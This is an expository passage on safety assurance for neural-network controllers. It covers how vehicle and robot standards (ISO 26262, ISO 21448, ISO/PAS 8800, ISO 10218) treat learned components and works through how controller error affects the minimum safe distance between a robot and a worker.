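The network's error and the model's error can total at most 5 centimetres. Halving ε through better training would raise the limit for m only from 4 to 4.5 centimetres, so more tests under difficult conditions would do more to strengthen this assurance case.

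### What road-vehicle and robot standards require

Three documents matter most for learned functions in road vehicles, and none of them sets a value for ε.

ISO 26262 deals with faults in hardware and software. It sets numerical targets for random hardware failures, the strictest being less than one failure in 100 million hours. It has no such target for software; engineers must instead follow prescribed methods of design, review and testing, and explain in a safety case why the result is safe. Approximation error does not fit this scheme well, because the network's software can work exactly as designed and still give the wrong command.

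ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise without any fault, for example because a sensor or an algorithm isn't good enough for the situation. Manufacturers must search for conditions that trigger such hazards, define how much risk is acceptable and show that the remaining risk is below that limit. Burton and colleagues used an early version of the standard to find sounds that could mislead their classifier. They note that it requires quantitative targets for each function, so the manufacturer has to derive and justify them.

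ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, applies these ideas to artificial intelligence in vehicles. It requires an assurance argument for the learned component and covers safety requirements, data, verification and monitoring in use. According to Paterson and colleagues, AMLAS supported the work on this document. A proof of ε could serve as verification evidence under ISO/PAS 8800 if the manufacturer can justify the value of ε.

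The main standard for industrial robots is ISO 10218, updated in 2025. It focuses on safety functions, such as an emergency stop or a speed limit, that work even if the normal controller's output is wrong. Many of these functions must have a probability of dangerous failure below one in a million per hour. A manufacturer can therefore use a neural controller for the robot's normal movements without proving much about it, as long as conventional safety functions can always intervene. Nuclear regulators expect more. Joint principles from the Canadian, British and American authorities, which Abeywickrama and colleagues used as a guide, call for assurance that matches the system's autonomy and the possible consequences, and that continues throughout the system's life.

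The rules for people and robots sharing a space include a minimum distance between them. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* describes a simulated warehouse where a runtime monitor checked such a distance between a gantry robot and a worker. The distance must cover how far the person and the robot can both move before the robot stops, plus allowances for reach and measurement errors. If a person walks at 1.6 metres per second and the robot takes 0.1 seconds to react and 0.3 seconds to stop, the person covers 64 centimetres. A robot moving at 1 metre per second covers another 25 centimetres, so the total is 89 centimetres before the allowances.

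A neural controller's error has no effect on this distance if a separate safety function limits the robot's speed to 1 metre per second. Without that limit, an ε of 0.1 metres per second means the robot might be moving at 1.1 metres per second. It would then travel further and take longer to stop, which would increase the minimum distance by about 9 centimetres.
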